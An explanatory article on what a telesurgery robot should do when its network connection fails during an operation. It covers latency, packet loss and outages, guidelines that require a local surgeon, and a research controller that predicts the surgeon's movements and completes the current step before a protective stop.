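# When the connection fails during remote surgery: should the robot continue on its own?

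## How remote surgery works and what happens when the connection fails

In remote surgery, or telesurgery, a surgeon operates from another location by controlling a robot at the patient's side over a network. The surgeon sits at a console with hand controls, foot pedals and a screen. The robot has several arms that hold a camera and slim instruments, which usually enter the body through small cuts. A team in the operating room does whatever must be done by hand, and it usually includes a local surgeon, meaning a qualified surgeon at the patient's hospital who can take over. Remote surgery lets a specialist treat patients who are far away, but it depends on a connection that can fail during the operation.

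*Feasibility and safety of remote robotic hepatectomy* describes a series of liver operations that surgeons in Wuhan performed on patients in Guiyang. During the sixth, a network cable came loose and the work stopped for about three minutes. It then resumed, and the patient had no complications. When the connection fails partway through an operation like this, the patient is under anaesthetic with instruments inside the abdomen, and nobody knows at first how long the interruption will last. Even three minutes is a long time if a vessel is bleeding.

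### The control loop

A connection failure interrupts the exchange of movements and video between the surgeon and the robot. When the surgeon's right hand shifts a few millimetres, sensors in the hand control measure the change in position and angle, and the console writes it into a packet, a small addressed parcel of data. *A Comprehensive Analysis of the Effects of Network Quality of Service* (Zhang, Roodabeh and Alemzadeh, 2026) describes a simulator in which the console sends about 1,000 packets a second using UDP, a protocol that does not check whether packets arrive. Software on the robot's side unpacks them, adds up the small changes, converts them from the console's coordinates to the robot's, and calculates the joint angles needed to position the instrument's tip correctly. On a real robot, motors then turn the joints. The camera films the result, and the video travels back to the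 surgeon's screen. The simulator sends this video using TCP, a protocol that resends missing data. If the tip has gone slightly too far, the surgeon can see this on the screen and correct it.

The control loop runs from the surgeon's hand to the instrument and back to the surgeon's eye. A surgeon who commands each movement is "in the loop", while one who watches a machine work and can intervene is "on the loop".

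The robot's controller in such a system contains no plan of the operation. It follows the latest packets, so when they stop arriving it has no movements to carry out, unless engineers have given it other software. Surgeons also disconnect their hands from the instruments on purpose, using a foot pedal called the clutch, so that they can move their hands back to a comfortable position. Instruments therefore routinely stand still inside a patient. An unplanned stop is different because it can come in the middle of a cut and last for an unknown time.

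Hospitals add back-ups to this chain. *Reliability of urological telesurgery compared with local surgery* (Wang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) reports the first randomised trial comparing remote with local robotic surgery, and its equipment is a fair example of a well-funded set-up. Commands and video ran over a dedicated line with a back-up. The surgeon talked with staff in the operating room over a separate 5G wireless link. A local surgeon could take control of the same robot arms from a second console in the operating room.

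### Latency, jitter, packet loss and outage

Latency is the delay between the surgeon's movement and the surgeon seeing its result on screen, where the instrument appears to trail the hand. It is the sum of several delays. In *Safety and reliability of telesurgery in China*, an early clinical trial, the network round trip took 38 milliseconds on average, coding and decoding the video took 20, and displaying it took 21, for a total of roughly 80. A paper that reports only the network delay therefore understates the latency the surgeon experiences.

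The distance between surgeon and patient sets a minimum delay. *The Path to Global Equity in Surgical Care* reports an average latency of 164 milliseconds for operations between Asia and the Middle East, over a round trip of 28,000 km. Light travels through glass fibre at about 200,000 km a second, so about 140 of those milliseconds are travel time, which better equipment at either end could not remove.

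Studies disagree on how much latency a surgeon can tolerate. *Remote telesurgery in humans*, a systematic review by Barba, Stramiello and colleagues (2022), cites studies that found impairment at 135 milliseconds and even at 50, but also a successful experiment with delays of 450 to 900. One experienced team reported that surgeons have to slow down above about 200 milliseconds to avoid overshooting. Slowing down seems to work quite well when the delay is steady. *Remote Teleoperation of Endovascular Robots* (2026) tested people steering a robot that works inside blood vessels. They reached the target in 30 of 32 attempts with a one-way delay of 15 milliseconds and in the same number with a delay of 300, though errors per attempt rose from 0.56 to 0.84.

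Jitter is variation in the delay. Zhang and colleagues model a connection with an average delay of 100 milliseconds as a fixed 70 milliseconds plus a random extra that averages 30, and the random part causes the jitter. In theory, a surgeon can learn to work with a constant delay but not with jitter, which makes the instrument hesitate and then catch up unpredictably. The evidence for this is thin. The blood-vessel experiment held the delay at 200 milliseconds and raised the jitter. Participants were slowest at 20 milliseconds of jitter but faster at 80 than with almost none, so the differences look more like chance than a consistent effect. Failures rose from two to four across the higher settings, too few to support a conclusion. Most of the clinical papers that Barba and colleagues reviewed add little because they reported only an average latency.

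Packet loss means some packets never arrive, and what the surgeon notices depends on which ones are lost. Missing video data can spoil the picture. Zhang and colleagues cite a test over 2,000 km in which losses of 3% to 7% corrupted image frames and distracted the operators. Missing commands are harder to spot. If each packet carries a small change of position, losing one leaves the instrument slightly short of where the surgeon meant it to go.

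At 1,000 packets a second, losing one packet matters little, but losses come in bursts. Interference, congestion or the handover between mobile masts can lose hundreds of milliseconds of data at a time. Zhang and colleagues therefore model the connection as switching at random between a "good" state with few losses and a "bad" state with many, passing through two intermediate states. *TEAR* (2026), a study of general-purpose robots in simulation, found that moderate packet loss had little effect on whether operators completed the task, while severe loss made them fail more often. Latency mainly made them slower.

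An outage is a complete interruption of the connection. The picture freezes or goes black and the instruments stop responding. Where a burst of packet loss ends and an outage begins is a matter of convention; two seconds is one threshold in use. Loss percentages can hide the difference completely. In Zhang and colleagues' model of interruptions,

loss rate = E[L] / (E[L] + C)

where E[L] is the average length of an interruption and C is the minimum stretch of normal traffic before the next one. Take interruptions of anything up to two seconds, so one second on average, with one second of normal traffic in between. The loss rate is 1 / (1 + 1), or 50%. The team also tested 50% packet loss in short bursts. The two connections have the same headline figure, but one gives a surgeon a bad stutter and the other a string of blackouts.

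### What exactly has failed

"The connection is down" can describe several situations, and the options differ between them.

A surgeon's commands can stop reaching the robot while the video continues. This seems to have happened in the first of five operations in Brazil described in *Clinical application of robotic telesurgery in the Brazilian public health system*. A local cable came loose, which cut off the surgeon's commands, and the bedside surgeon took over. The team recorded no video freeze or loss of sound in any of the five cases. A remote surgeon in that position can no longer control the instruments but can still see the patient and advise the person who takes over.

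Losing the video while commands still get through is in one respect more dangerous than the reverse, because the surgeon's hands keep moving instruments that the surgeon cannot see. The sensible response is for the surgeon to press the clutch or let go at once. An automatic response also has to cover this case, which a robot that checks only whether commands are arriving would miss.

In both situations the robot still works. Its arms can move, and its camera can still send video from inside the patient to a computer in the same room. A local surgeon at a second console can therefore continue the operation with the same arms, and a computer could conceivably control them autonomously.

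Autonomous software could address lost connections, but not equipment failure in general. If a motor or the controller breaks down, the software would be driving a broken machine, and so would a surgeon at the second console. The team has to take the instruments out and continue by hand.

### How much surgical robots do on their own

Engineers commonly grade the autonomy of surgical robots from 0 to 5.

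| Level | What the robot does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0, no autonomy | Follows the surgeon's movements | The da Vinci keyhole-surgery robot |
| 1, assistance | Steadies or limits a tool that the surgeon moves | The Steady Hand robot, which damps tremor in eye surgery |
| 2, task autonomy | Carries out one task that the surgeon has laid out | A row of stitches along a line the surgeon has marked |
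| 3, conditional autonomy | Draws up a plan and carries it out once the surgeon approves | CyberKnife, which aims radiation at tumours |
| 4, high autonomy | Plans and performs an operation while a surgeon supervises | A gallbladder removal with a surgeon only watching |
| 5, full autonomy | Performs the whole operation without a surgeon | The same gallbladder removal with no surgeon at all |

The named robots are examples from *Robot Autonomy for Surgery* (Yip and Das, 2017). That paper uses a four-step scale (direct control, shared control, supervised autonomy, full autonomy), so the robots' placement among the six levels is approximate. The examples for levels 2, 4 and 5 are illustrations, not products.

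Today's remote systems are at level 0, with some level 1 features such as tremor filtering. A heart-valve robot in Xiamen, described in Xinhua's *Across China* (2026), has more built-in safeguards than most. It pauses every 3 to 5 millimetres until the surgeon confirms. In an outage, that pause would stop the instrument within a few millimetres. The robot also sounds an alarm or shuts down beyond preset boundaries. The surgeon who uses it still calls it a precision tool that cannot make its own decisions or respond to emergencies.

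The scale fits a lost connection badly because every level up to 4 is defined with a surgeon present. Finishing a row of stitches is level 2 work, but if the robot does it during an outage and the local surgeon is not watching, the supervision is level 5.

### From one gallbladder to several hundred operations

The field's founding event was Operation Lindbergh in 2001, when Jacques Marescaux's team in New York removed the gallbladder of a patient in Strasbourg, using a robot named Zeus controlled over a fibre-optic line. Barba and colleagues report that the operation took 54 minutes, with a delay of 155 milliseconds and no complications. They also give a distance of 14,000 km, which must be the round trip, since the cities are little more than 6,000 km apart.

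For nearly two decades afterward, surgeons reported few remote operations. Barba and colleagues found eight papers from 2001 to 2020 that described 73 cases in total, including one on a cadaver. One Canadian service accounted for 43 of the cases, with surgeons in Hamilton, Ontario, operating on patients in North Bay, 400 km away.

Remote surgery then became more common, above all in China. In the trial by Wang and colleagues, 32 patients had a prostate or part of a kidney removed by remote surgery over distances of 1,000 to 2,800 km. The probability of success was no worse than with local robotic surgery, within a margin of 10 percentage points that the researchers had set beforehand. The surgeons had excellent connections and had each done more than 500 robotic operations, so the result applies to experts working in good conditions. *Clinical Recommendations for Remote Robotic Assisted Surgery*,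 a consensus guideline by Fong, Raptis and colleagues (2026), put the world total at over 500 human cases, which is probably low by now. The maker of the Chinese robot Toumai claimed nearly 800 remote operations by February 2026, an unaudited figure, according to Reuters' *Shanghai MicroPort MedBot Receives Over 200 Orders for Toumai Surgical Robot*.

China approved the remote version of Toumai in April 2025. In June 2026, MicroPort MedBot announced that the system had received European certification for remote surgery in four specialties (*Toumai® Surgical Robotic System Receives EU CE MDR Certification for Robot-Assisted Telesurgery*, 2026). By then, a surgeon in London had used it to remove the prostate of a patient in Gibraltar, about 2,400 km away (Chen, *Milestones for China's medical AI as robot wins EU nod*, 2026).

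The United States is further behind. Intuitive, the American company that makes da Vinci, demonstrated a transatlantic link in July 2025, but on a tissue model. Its remote software was still investigational, according to Whooley's *Intuitive demos 4,000-mile telesurgery with da Vinci 5 surgical robot* (2025). The first remote operation between two American hospitals took place on 25 October 2026. Vipul Patel, at a hospital in Celebration, Florida, removed the prostate of a 66-year-old man in Minneola, 35 miles away. ABC News' *Doctor performs surgery on patient at hospital 35 miles away using robotics* (2026) also reports that the same study had already included nearly a dozen operations between Orlando and Luanda, Angola. The Florida operation used a Toumai robot and took 103 minutes, according to Eastmoney's *国产机器人助力完成美国首例远程手术 已在20多个国家创造历史* (2026).

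A second surgeon, Marcio Moschovas, stayed with the patient throughout, with a team ready to intervene. The Food and Drug Administration had allowed the operation as research, which does not amount to approving the system. WDBO's *An AdventHealth surgeon successfully performed remote telesurgery on a patient* (2026) reports that the researchers are studying several questions, including what happens if equipment or connectivity fails. No news outlet appears to have reported a second operation between American hospitals since then.

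### The three courses

When the connection fails during an operation, three courses are open:

- The robot can stop, hold still and leave the patient to the local surgeon.
- It can complete the step in hand, bring the patient to a point where waiting does no growing harm, and then stop.
- It can perform all the remaining steps and finish the operation alone.

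## The case for stopping and handing over to a surgeon in the room

Clinical guidelines for remote surgery assume that when the connection fails, the robot will stop and a local surgeon will take over. One argument for this is that stopping is simpler than continuing. To stop, the software must detect that commands have ceased to arrive and hold the arms in position, which leaves the patient more or less as the surgeon left them. Engineers can test this repeatedly by unplugging a cable. A robot that continues operating has to recognise tissue, judge the depth of a cut and respond to changes as they happen. If it gets any of that wrong, it adds a new injury when the remote surgeon may be unable to see the instruments.

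A surgeon at the table can also get information that a camera does not supply. They can put a hand into the abdomen and feel the pulse in a vessel hidden under fat, check how much blood is on the swabs, and ask the anaesthetist whether the patient's blood pressure is falling. They can also change the plan, for instance by packing a bleeding area and finishing the operation another day.

The strongest argument for handing over to a surgeon in the room is probably that the hospital needs one there anyway. Fong and colleagues' table of published series of remote operations on humans contains two conversions, in which the team abandoned the remote procedure and continued another way. Both come from a series between Baltimore and Rome, published in 2003. One patient developed a severe disturbance of heart rhythm, and in the other, scar tissue made it impossible to isolate the kidney properly.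 Software built to handle outages would not have solved either medical problem, nor would it help with a broken motor. If a hospital has to keep a surgeon ready for such events, having the same surgeon cover a lost connection adds little cost.

### From lost signal to local control

A common way to detect a lost connection is a timer that resets whenever a packet arrives. If the timer runs out, the software treats the connection as lost. The instruments have already stopped moving by then, but the software adds a protective stop, in which the robot holds still and ignores new commands until a person resets it. Without this stop, delayed packets could arrive together when the connection returned and move the instrument suddenly, or the instrument could start following the surgeon's hands after they had shifted during the outage. The software also has to switch off any tool that cuts or seals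 with electric current, because the packet reporting that the surgeon has lifted a foot from the pedal may never arrive.

A longer limit on the timer avoids stopping the operation for trivial faults but delays the alarm. At 1,000 packets a second, a 50-millisecond gap means about 50 missing packets, which could mark a brief burst of interference or the start of a long outage.

When da Vinci detects a fault at a local console, it locks the arms and sounds an alarm, and staff either clear the fault or restart the system. The nearest thing to a common rule for remote systems is *Expert Consensus‐Based Technical Guidelines for Remote Robotic‐Assisted Surgery and Procedures* (Wang, Buehler and colleagues, 2025), whose authors include employees of Intuitive, Medtronic and Johnson & Johnson. The guidelines require manufacturers to build in fail-safe mechanisms and to assume that the network may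 be disrupted at any time. If the network stops detecting traffic between console and robot, it must notify the robotic system, which "should end the session". The guidelines use "should" for recommendations and "shall" for requirements, so ending the session is optional. The clause sets no time limit and does not describe what the arms do.

The same guidelines list IEC 80601-2-77, the international safety standard for robotic surgical equipment, among the standards that may apply. It belongs to a family of standards for electrical medical equipment with the general rule that a single fault must not create an unacceptable risk. The rule does not require a robot to freeze, so a manufacturer whose robot does freeze still has to show that freezing is acceptably safe, which depends partly on what the instruments were doing at the time.

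After the stop, the team tries to restore the connection. Sun, Cai and Ji (2026), in *Robotic telesurgery*, a Chinese review, describe a graded response: pause, lock the arms, change the communication route, or start a local takeover, according to thresholds the team set in advance. If a second line is already running, the system can switch to it automatically and very quickly. Morohashi and colleagues tested this with a main line and a backup between two hospitals in *Construction of redundant communications to enhance safety against communication interruptions* (2023). They shut down and restored one line or the other at random while 12 experienced surgeons operated on pigs. Over 16 operations, the system switched lines 175 times. The surgeons reported 15 abnormalities, none of which coincided with a switch.

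A backup line helps only if the fault is in the part of the route it duplicates. *Clinical application of robotic telesurgery in the Brazilian public health system* describes an operation in which the surgeon lost control because of a loose cable at the patient's hospital, between the network and the robot. The network itself kept working throughout. The paper concludes that teams should check and duplicate local cables as carefully as they do the long-distance link.

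If the connection does not come back, the local surgeon takes control, and programmes arrange this in different ways. In the randomised trial by Wang and colleagues, which used the Chinese MP1000 robot, the local surgeon would have moved to the second console. The protocol in *The Realization of a Remote Robotic Breast Surgery* called for an automatic switch from 5G to fibre, then an immediate pause if both failed. A scrubbed breast surgeon stood at the patient's side with authority to convert to open surgery. *A Pilot Study of Telerobotic Radical Thyroidectomy for Thyroid Cancer* describes senior surgeons waiting at the bedside to continue the operation with the robot.

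To continue by hand, the team must first take out the robot's instruments. Someone checks the camera picture, which is usually still available in the room, to see what each instrument is holding. A jaw closed on a bleeding vessel may be all that is stopping the bleeding, so nobody should open it until another clamp is in place. The team then opens the remaining jaws, using a manual release if the robot has lost power, straightens the instruments and draws them out. Next, staff undock the robot by detaching its arms from the tubes through which the instruments entered the body, and roll it away from the table. The surgeon can then work through the same small cuts with hand-held keyhole instruments, or make a larger cut.

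It is hard to find out how long the handover takes. Wang and colleagues write that switching to local control "can be rapid" but give no figure. None of their 32 remote operations needed the switch, so the trial did not measure how long it takes under pressure. The Brazilian paper reports that the bedside surgeon needed about ten minutes to finish the prostate operation, but not how long the patient waited for the handover. These gaps matter because the whole case depends on a person taking over in time.

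That Brazilian handover is still the best clinical evidence that the arrangement can work. The team had rehearsed the handover and agreed beforehand that a technical fault or a medical emergency could trigger it. The remote surgeon would judge when video or latency had become unacceptable, with no fixed numerical limit. The two sites confirmed the handover by voice, and the remote surgeon stayed at the console in case the fault could be repaired. However, the test was fairly easy, because the cable came loose near the end of a four-hour operation on a patient in reasonable health, and the bedside surgeon was experienced in robotic surgery.

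### What the consensus conference recommends

The most detailed emergency rules come from the Clinical Robotic Surgery Association, an international society that held a one-day consensus conference in California on 19 November 2025. Fong and colleagues published the results in 2026. The conference used the Danish model of consensus, in which experts present evidence and proposals to an audience and a jury of outsiders then reviews them. The association divided invited experts from 14 countries into five panels, which drafted 21 recommendations based on 229 articles. Each recommendation needed at least 80% agreement in an anonymous yes-or-no vote. The ten jurors, who had no expertise in remote surgery, included an epidemiologist, a patient advocate and a robotics engineer.

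The process was less strict than this sounds, since the final list includes two recommendations with panel votes of 76% and 78%, one of them on shared liability. But all eight emergency recommendations received at least 92%, and the jury approved every recommendation unanimously.

The emergency panel says preparation should depend on risk, which the team has to classify when it schedules the operation. The risk is high if the chance of major bleeding that needs a transfusion exceeds 1.5%, low-to-moderate if the chance is lower, and minimal if it is approximately zero. The patient's general health and the hospital's backup power and networks also count. Removal of the head of the pancreas is high-risk, with conversion in about 10% of robotic operations and transfusion in a similar share. Prostate removal is below the cut-off, with a transfusion rate of about 1.3%. The panel describes gallbladder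 removal as low-risk, but the only transfusion rate in its table for that operation is 2.0%, so a hospital that applied the cut-off literally would class one of the simplest remote operations as high-risk.

Every remote operation needs a local surgeon whose qualifications the hospital has formally checked and who is capable of "performing the procedure or hemorrhage control". The class of the operation determines where this surgeon has to be. In high-risk operations, the surgeon should be in the operating room during the critical parts. In others, being on site and available throughout is enough.

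The patient's hospital must have the equipment to finish the operation by keyhole or open surgery, or to perform an emergency operation to control damage, including vascular clamps, sutures and products that help blood to clot. This equipment must be immediately available for high-risk cases, but can be elsewhere in the operating suite for others. Matched blood should be ready for patients at high risk of bleeding. A smaller hospital also needs a formal plan for moving a patient to a larger one.

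The remaining recommendations concern what people do. The two sites must share an emergency plan that covers uncontrolled bleeding and failures of the robot or the connection. Before each operation, the teams should hold a briefing to settle who makes the decision in each type of emergency. They must also rehearse emergency undocking, conversion for bleeding and communication failure before a programme starts and periodically afterward. In their discussion, Fong and colleagues add that the surgeon should check how the network is performing before dividing or repairing a major vessel, and then decide whether to go ahead. This could keep some outages from happening during the riskiest steps, though it would not prevent the outages themselves.

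The panel rated the evidence for requiring a local surgeon as low but the recommendation as strong. This is defensible when the alternative is a patient with an open abdomen and nobody qualified to deal with it, but no study has compared remote surgery with and without a local surgeon. Commercial interests do not obviously explain the rule. Seven authors list an affiliation with a company that makes surgical robots or provides remote-surgery services. Those companies could sell to more hospitals if the staffing rules were looser, but a death in a hospital with no surgeon would hurt all of them.

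### Stricter rules in Japan, and silence on autonomy

The Japan Surgical Society's *Clinical practice guidelines for telesurgery, 2nd Edition* (Mori, Hirano and colleagues, 2026) focus on what they call telesurgical support, in which control of the robot passes between a local and a remote surgeon during the operation. The local surgeon is the primary surgeon and carries the main responsibility. The local team must be able to complete the operation without the remote surgeon, so skill in controlling bleeding would not be enough. The local surgeon needs board certification, a robotic-surgery certificate, and either experience of the planned procedure or at least one session of direct instruction in it. The hospital must already have performed the robotic procedure at least once.

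Mori and colleagues recommend backup lines from more than one carrier, and want hospitals to confirm beforehand that the robot behaves properly when a line drops or returns and when the system switches lines. Robots must have functions that reduce stoppages and malfunctions during interruptions, and the console must record every transfer of control. Local staff take the lead in deciding whether to suspend or end remote control, using a manual that sets out the criteria for conversion. The surgical plan may change during the operation only if the local hospital could complete the new procedure alone.

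The Society of Robotic Surgery, another international association, has published two documents on remote surgery. Frenkel and colleagues reviewed them in *A proposed ethical framework for informed consent in elective robotic telesurgery* (2026), together with guidance from the Japan Surgical Society and the European Association of Urology. All four describe a partnership between a local and a remote surgeon, and none discusses an operation without a local surgeon. *Implementation and preliminary clinical application of a robotic thoracic telesurgery program* describes a Brazilian chest-surgery programme that followed principles which, according to the paper, the Society of Robotic Surgery later adopted. The programme's rule was that a bedside surgeon would take control if latency went above 200 milliseconds. Latency stayed well below that in both of its operations, so the team never had to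 use the rule.

No published recommendation from the consensus conference or the Japan Surgical Society permits a robot to continue operating alone during an outage. Fong and colleagues mention semi-autonomous functions only as a longer-term prospect. The industry guidelines by Wang and colleagues explicitly exclude robots that operate without a remote operator's direct input. Sun and colleagues go furthest, accepting limited autonomy as a buffer against delay and short interruptions, provided that the surgeon keeps decision-making authority and final control. They still reject the robot as an independent operator.

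The consensus panels wrote their guidelines for the equipment hospitals have now, which cannot continue an operation on its own. They did not compare a robot that stops with one that continues. The guidelines are therefore good evidence that experts want a surgeon in the building, but much weaker evidence about what the robot should do in the minutes before that surgeon takes over.

### When holding still does harm

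A motionless instrument is usually harmless, even when it is gripping something. Surgeons using a robot often leave one arm holding tissue aside for long periods while they work with two others. But the liver and other organs near the diaphragm move with each breath, so a fixed jaw can pull on them. A grip meant to last two seconds may also be tighter than one meant to last longer.

Bleeding is a more serious problem, because stopping the robot does not slow it. Suppose a vessel is losing 200 millilitres a minute when the picture freezes. Over three minutes, the length of the interruption in the Wuhan liver series, the patient would lose 600 millilitres. In the trial by Wang and colleagues, the median blood loss for an entire remote operation was 50 millilitres. The bedside assistant is best placed to act in those minutes, and can often press on the bleeding point or clear the blood with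 a hand-held instrument, but may not be able to repair the vessel.

Waiting can also cause harm that nobody in the room can see. To remove part of a kidney, surgeons usually clamp its artery to prevent heavy bleeding while they cut and stitch, which leaves the kidney without a blood supply. In the same trial, the median clamping time in remote operations was 16 minutes. If the connection fails during that period, the kidney deteriorates while the team waits. Surgeons generally try to release the clamp within about 25 to 30 minutes, which leaves time for a three-minute pause but probably not for a long attempt at repair followed by a slow handover. The team cannot simply remove the clamp, because the cut surface of the kidney may still be open.

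Supporters of stopping can reply that their rules already cover these cases. A high-risk operation has a surgeon in the room for the parts in which waiting is dangerous, and Sun and colleagues advise teams to choose operations with controllable bleeding and a clear route to local takeover. This is a good answer for major liver or pancreas surgery, but it is less convincing for operations below the high-risk line, where the local surgeon may be elsewhere in the building and has to reach the room, scrub and find out what has happened. Severe bleeding is rare in those operations, but when it occurs, that delay is dangerous. A hospital could avoid most of the delay by keeping the local surgeon scrubbed throughout, as the breast-surgery team did, but this would occupy a second surgeon for the whole operation.

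### Where surgeons are scarcest

The other weak point is harder to fix with better staffing, because some places have no staff to add. The industry guidelines by Wang and colleagues open with the shortage that remote surgery is supposed to relieve. More than a third of counties in the United States have no surgeon, and the country could be short of up to 30,200 surgeons by 2034. Four people helped write both those guidelines and the consensus recommendations, which would require a hospital in one of those counties to find a surgeon before it could take part.

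If the local surgeon must be able to perform the planned operation, remote surgery mostly brings a better surgeon to a place that already has a competent one. That can be worth doing, particularly for cancer operations in which experience matters, but it does much less to expand access to surgery. The Japanese rules come close to requiring a capable local surgeon, since they allow a hospital to receive remote help only with procedures it has already performed.

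The words "or hemorrhage control" in the consensus recommendation set a looser standard for the surgeon in the room. Many smaller hospitals have a general surgeon who would meet it, someone who can open an abdomen, clamp a vessel and pack a wound but has never removed a prostate. In an outage, that surgeon would stop the bleeding, keep the patient stable and wait for the connection to return. If it did not, they could close the wound temporarily and send the patient to a larger hospital, so the requirements for damage-control instruments and a transfer plan are especially important here. The hospital would need remote help only for the specialist skills, which are scarce in many regions.

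Stabilising the patient until another surgeon can take over works better for some operations than for others. A patient whose gallbladder is half detached can probably wait once the bleeding is under control. After a prostate has been removed, someone has to rejoin the bladder to the urethra, and a catheter and drains are only temporary measures. The patient may then face a journey and a second anaesthetic because of a network fault. A hospital using the looser standard should therefore ask, for each stage of the operation, whether its own surgeon could make the patient safe to transport. The recommendation does not go into that detail.

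The hospital may also lack the equipment a surgeon would need to take over. In the second of the five Brazilian operations, the removal of a fatty lump from behind the throat, the bedside surgeon answered "Depends" when asked whether the model was safe for the patient. The concern was the hospital's lack of suitable equipment for head and neck surgery, not the remote system. A conversion there could have left a capable surgeon without the right tools.

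Local surgeons' skills can also decline. Sun and colleagues point out that local teams tend to be weaker in remote areas, and that if distant experts always perform the key steps, local doctors get less practice operating and handling complications. A programme that relies on a local surgeon as backup could therefore gradually erode the skills that surgeon would need. The Japanese arrangement partly guards against this by keeping the local surgeon in charge and passing control back and forth.

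These replies don't apply to a hospital with no surgeon of any kind. Mori and colleagues call remote surgery in such a place "full telesurgery". They consider it technically feasible, but Japan has not approved it, and they write that it would have to guarantee "extremely high reliability and safety". Their table of who responds to an emergency lists local staff other than a surgeon for full telesurgery. Those staff could stop the robot and look after the patient, but if the connection stayed down they would have nobody to hand the operation to.

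## The case for letting the robot complete the current step and then stop

When a robot stops because its connection has failed, its instruments stay where the last packet left them, which may be an unsafe place to wait. If a needle is halfway through the wall of a vessel, for example, each breath moves the tissue, and a needle held still can tear it. A surgeon called away at that moment would finish the pass, leave the thread slack and then put the instruments down. Supporters of bridging autonomy want software to do something similar during an interruption: move the instruments to the nearest safe state, where the robot can stop and the patient can wait without growing harm, and then stop.

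The software would only finish a movement that the remote surgeon had already begun, and would not choose the next part of the operation. A local surgeon could still take over afterwards, so a hospital could follow every staffing rule in the consensus recommendations and use bridging autonomy only for the minutes before that surgeon is ready.

Some moments seem worse than others for an interruption. When Zhang and colleagues degraded the connection during a simulated exercise, participants dropped objects mostly while lifting them or bringing the two instruments together for a handover. About 70% of collisions happened as the instruments came together.

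Someone also has to take stopped instruments out of the patient. *Systems-theoretic Safety Assessment of Robotic Telesurgical Systems* (2015) lists incidents from the Food and Drug Administration's database, including one in which a surgeon lost control of the arms about three and a half hours into a pancreas operation and the team switched to open surgery. According to the paper, the lack of touch feedback makes it hard to extract a malfunctioning instrument safely, and torn tissue can cause lasting harm or death. The robot in that operation was faulty, but when only the connection fails, software could in principle open an instrument's jaws or draw it clear before anyone has to remove it.

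### The Roodabeh and Alemzadeh system

In *Activity-Aware Recovery from Network Communication Loss in Teleoperated Robotic Surgery*, Roodabeh and Alemzadeh (2026) describe the most fully developed system of this kind. Their software runs on the robot's side of the network, so it can still read the robot's joint sensors and camera when the connection fails. They built it for peg transfer, an exercise from a standard training course in keyhole surgery. The trainee lifts a small object, called the peg, off one pole with the left grasper, passes it to the right grasper in mid-air and places it on another pole.

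The controller has four modes. Normally it passes the surgeon's commands straight to the robot. When packets are lost, it predicts the missing commands. If nothing has arrived after two seconds, it runs learned movement patterns until the peg is on its new pole, then enters a protective stop.

To choose between these modes, the controller has to detect whether the connection has failed. Each packet carries a serial number, and a network monitor records when it arrives. The monitor calculates the median time gap between recent packets and the standard deviation, which measures how much the gaps vary. A jump in the serial numbers immediately shows that packets are missing. When no packets arrive, a failure is harder to identify because the next packet may only be late.

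The controller therefore sets a time limit and keeps updating it:

T = M + c₁ · c₂ · σ

T is how long the controller waits for the next packet before it starts predicting. M is the median gap, σ is the standard deviation, and c₁ is a constant that the controller tunes to recent traffic. The factor c₂ depends on what the surgeon was doing:

c₂ = γ + (1 − γ) · tanh[δ(1 − d)]

Here d is the size of the last movement on a scale from 0 to 1, γ is the lowest value c₂ can take, and δ sets how sharply c₂ responds to movement. Tanh starts at 0 and levels off at 1. The controller waits longer when the instrument is almost still, because c₂ is then close to 1, and c₂ falls to γ during the largest movements.

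Suppose, for illustration, that the median gap is 20 milliseconds, the standard deviation is 40, c₁ = 1, γ = 0.2 and δ = 3. The controller then waits about 60 milliseconds when the instrument is nearly still and 28 milliseconds in the middle of the largest movement. The shorter limit makes sense because a missing command during a large movement takes the instrument further off course, and large commands tend to come one after another.

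Roodabeh and Alemzadeh compared this adaptive timer with simpler ones on a simulated connection that lost 25% of packets and added a random delay averaging 50 milliseconds. A timer based on the mean gap took 131 milliseconds to react, because occasional long delays pull the mean up, and the instrument strayed 12.34 mm from the surgeon's intended path. A timer based on the median alone reacted in 85 milliseconds and reduced the deviation to 8.09 mm, but had a false alarm rate of 27%. The adaptive timer reacted in 94 milliseconds, kept false alarms below 1% and cut the deviation to 3.62 mm. It still had a miss rate of 19%, so it only partly solves the problem.

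### Predicting the surgeon, then following a pattern

Once the timer runs out, a transformer, the type of neural network used in language models, takes over from the surgeon. It takes the last second of instrument movement and video as input, identifies the basic movement under way, such as approaching or grasping, and predicts the next second of movement. After that, it bases new predictions on its earlier ones, so errors accumulate. Roodabeh and Alemzadeh added random noise to the training data to make the model less sensitive to these errors. They also trained it on novices' recordings first and experts' last.

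If packets return within the two seconds, the surgeon regains control. When the serial numbers show a gap, the controller first fills in the missing commands and then carries out the new one. Because the packets carry changes in position rather than absolute positions, any error in the predicted commands leaves the instrument offset from where the surgeon meant it to be. The surgeon has to notice the offset on the screen and correct it.

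After two seconds of silence the controller switches to dynamic movement primitives, which are equations that reproduce the shape of a demonstrated movement while steering towards a chosen target. The core equation for position is:

τ · dv/dt = α[β(g − p) − v] + f(θ)

with τ · dp/dt = v. Here p is the instrument's position, v is its velocity (scaled by τ), g is the target, and τ stretches or compresses the movement in time. The bracket behaves like a spring with a damper. The further the instrument is from the target, the harder the spring pulls, and the −v term slows the instrument so that it settles instead of oscillating. The constants α and β set the strength of both effects.

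On its own, the spring would pull the instrument more or less straight to the target, which is no use if a peg has to rise off its pole before it can move sideways. The term f(θ) adds the missing shape. It is a weighted sum of bell-shaped curves, 100 of them in the basic version, and training adjusts the weights until the path matches the demonstrations. The variable θ works as a clock that runs down:

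τ · dθ/dt = −α_θ · θ

θ starts at 1 and, with the paper's α_θ of 4, falls to about 2% of that by time τ. Because f is multiplied by θ, the learned shape fades and the spring brings the instrument to the target. The same pattern therefore still works if the target has moved or the movement must be slower. A similar equation handles rotation, and the poles and the other arm are treated as obstacles that push the path away.

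Roodabeh and Alemzadeh tested four versions of this idea and kept the most accurate one for each basic movement. For lifting the peg, the movement with the most failed demonstrations, they chose a version that learns from failed demonstrations as well as successful ones. To finish a transfer, the controller joins the patterns, starting each one where the last finished.

Completing the step depends on knowing where the target is. The paper suggests using depth cameras and object-recognition software to find the peg and where to grasp it, but it reports results for the accuracy of the path, not for the accuracy of locating the target. That gap is minor on a pegboard, where the poles are fixed, but it would be large in an abdomen.

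### An outage one second into a transfer

The paper gives the average duration of each movement in a transfer. The last column below shows what would happen to the peg if the robot stopped during that movement.

| Movement | Average duration (seconds) | Where the peg would be if the robot stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Left grasper approaches the peg | 4.40 | On its original pole |
| Left grasper closes | 1.22 | On its original pole |
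| Left grasper lifts the peg | 1.77 | In the left grasper |
| Right grasper approaches | 4.52 | In the left grasper |
| Right grasper closes | 1.93 | In one or both graspers |
| Left grasper opens | 0.91 | In one or both graspers |
| Left grasper withdraws | 1.11 | In the right grasper |
| Right grasper carries the peg to the new pole | 5.88 | In the right grasper |
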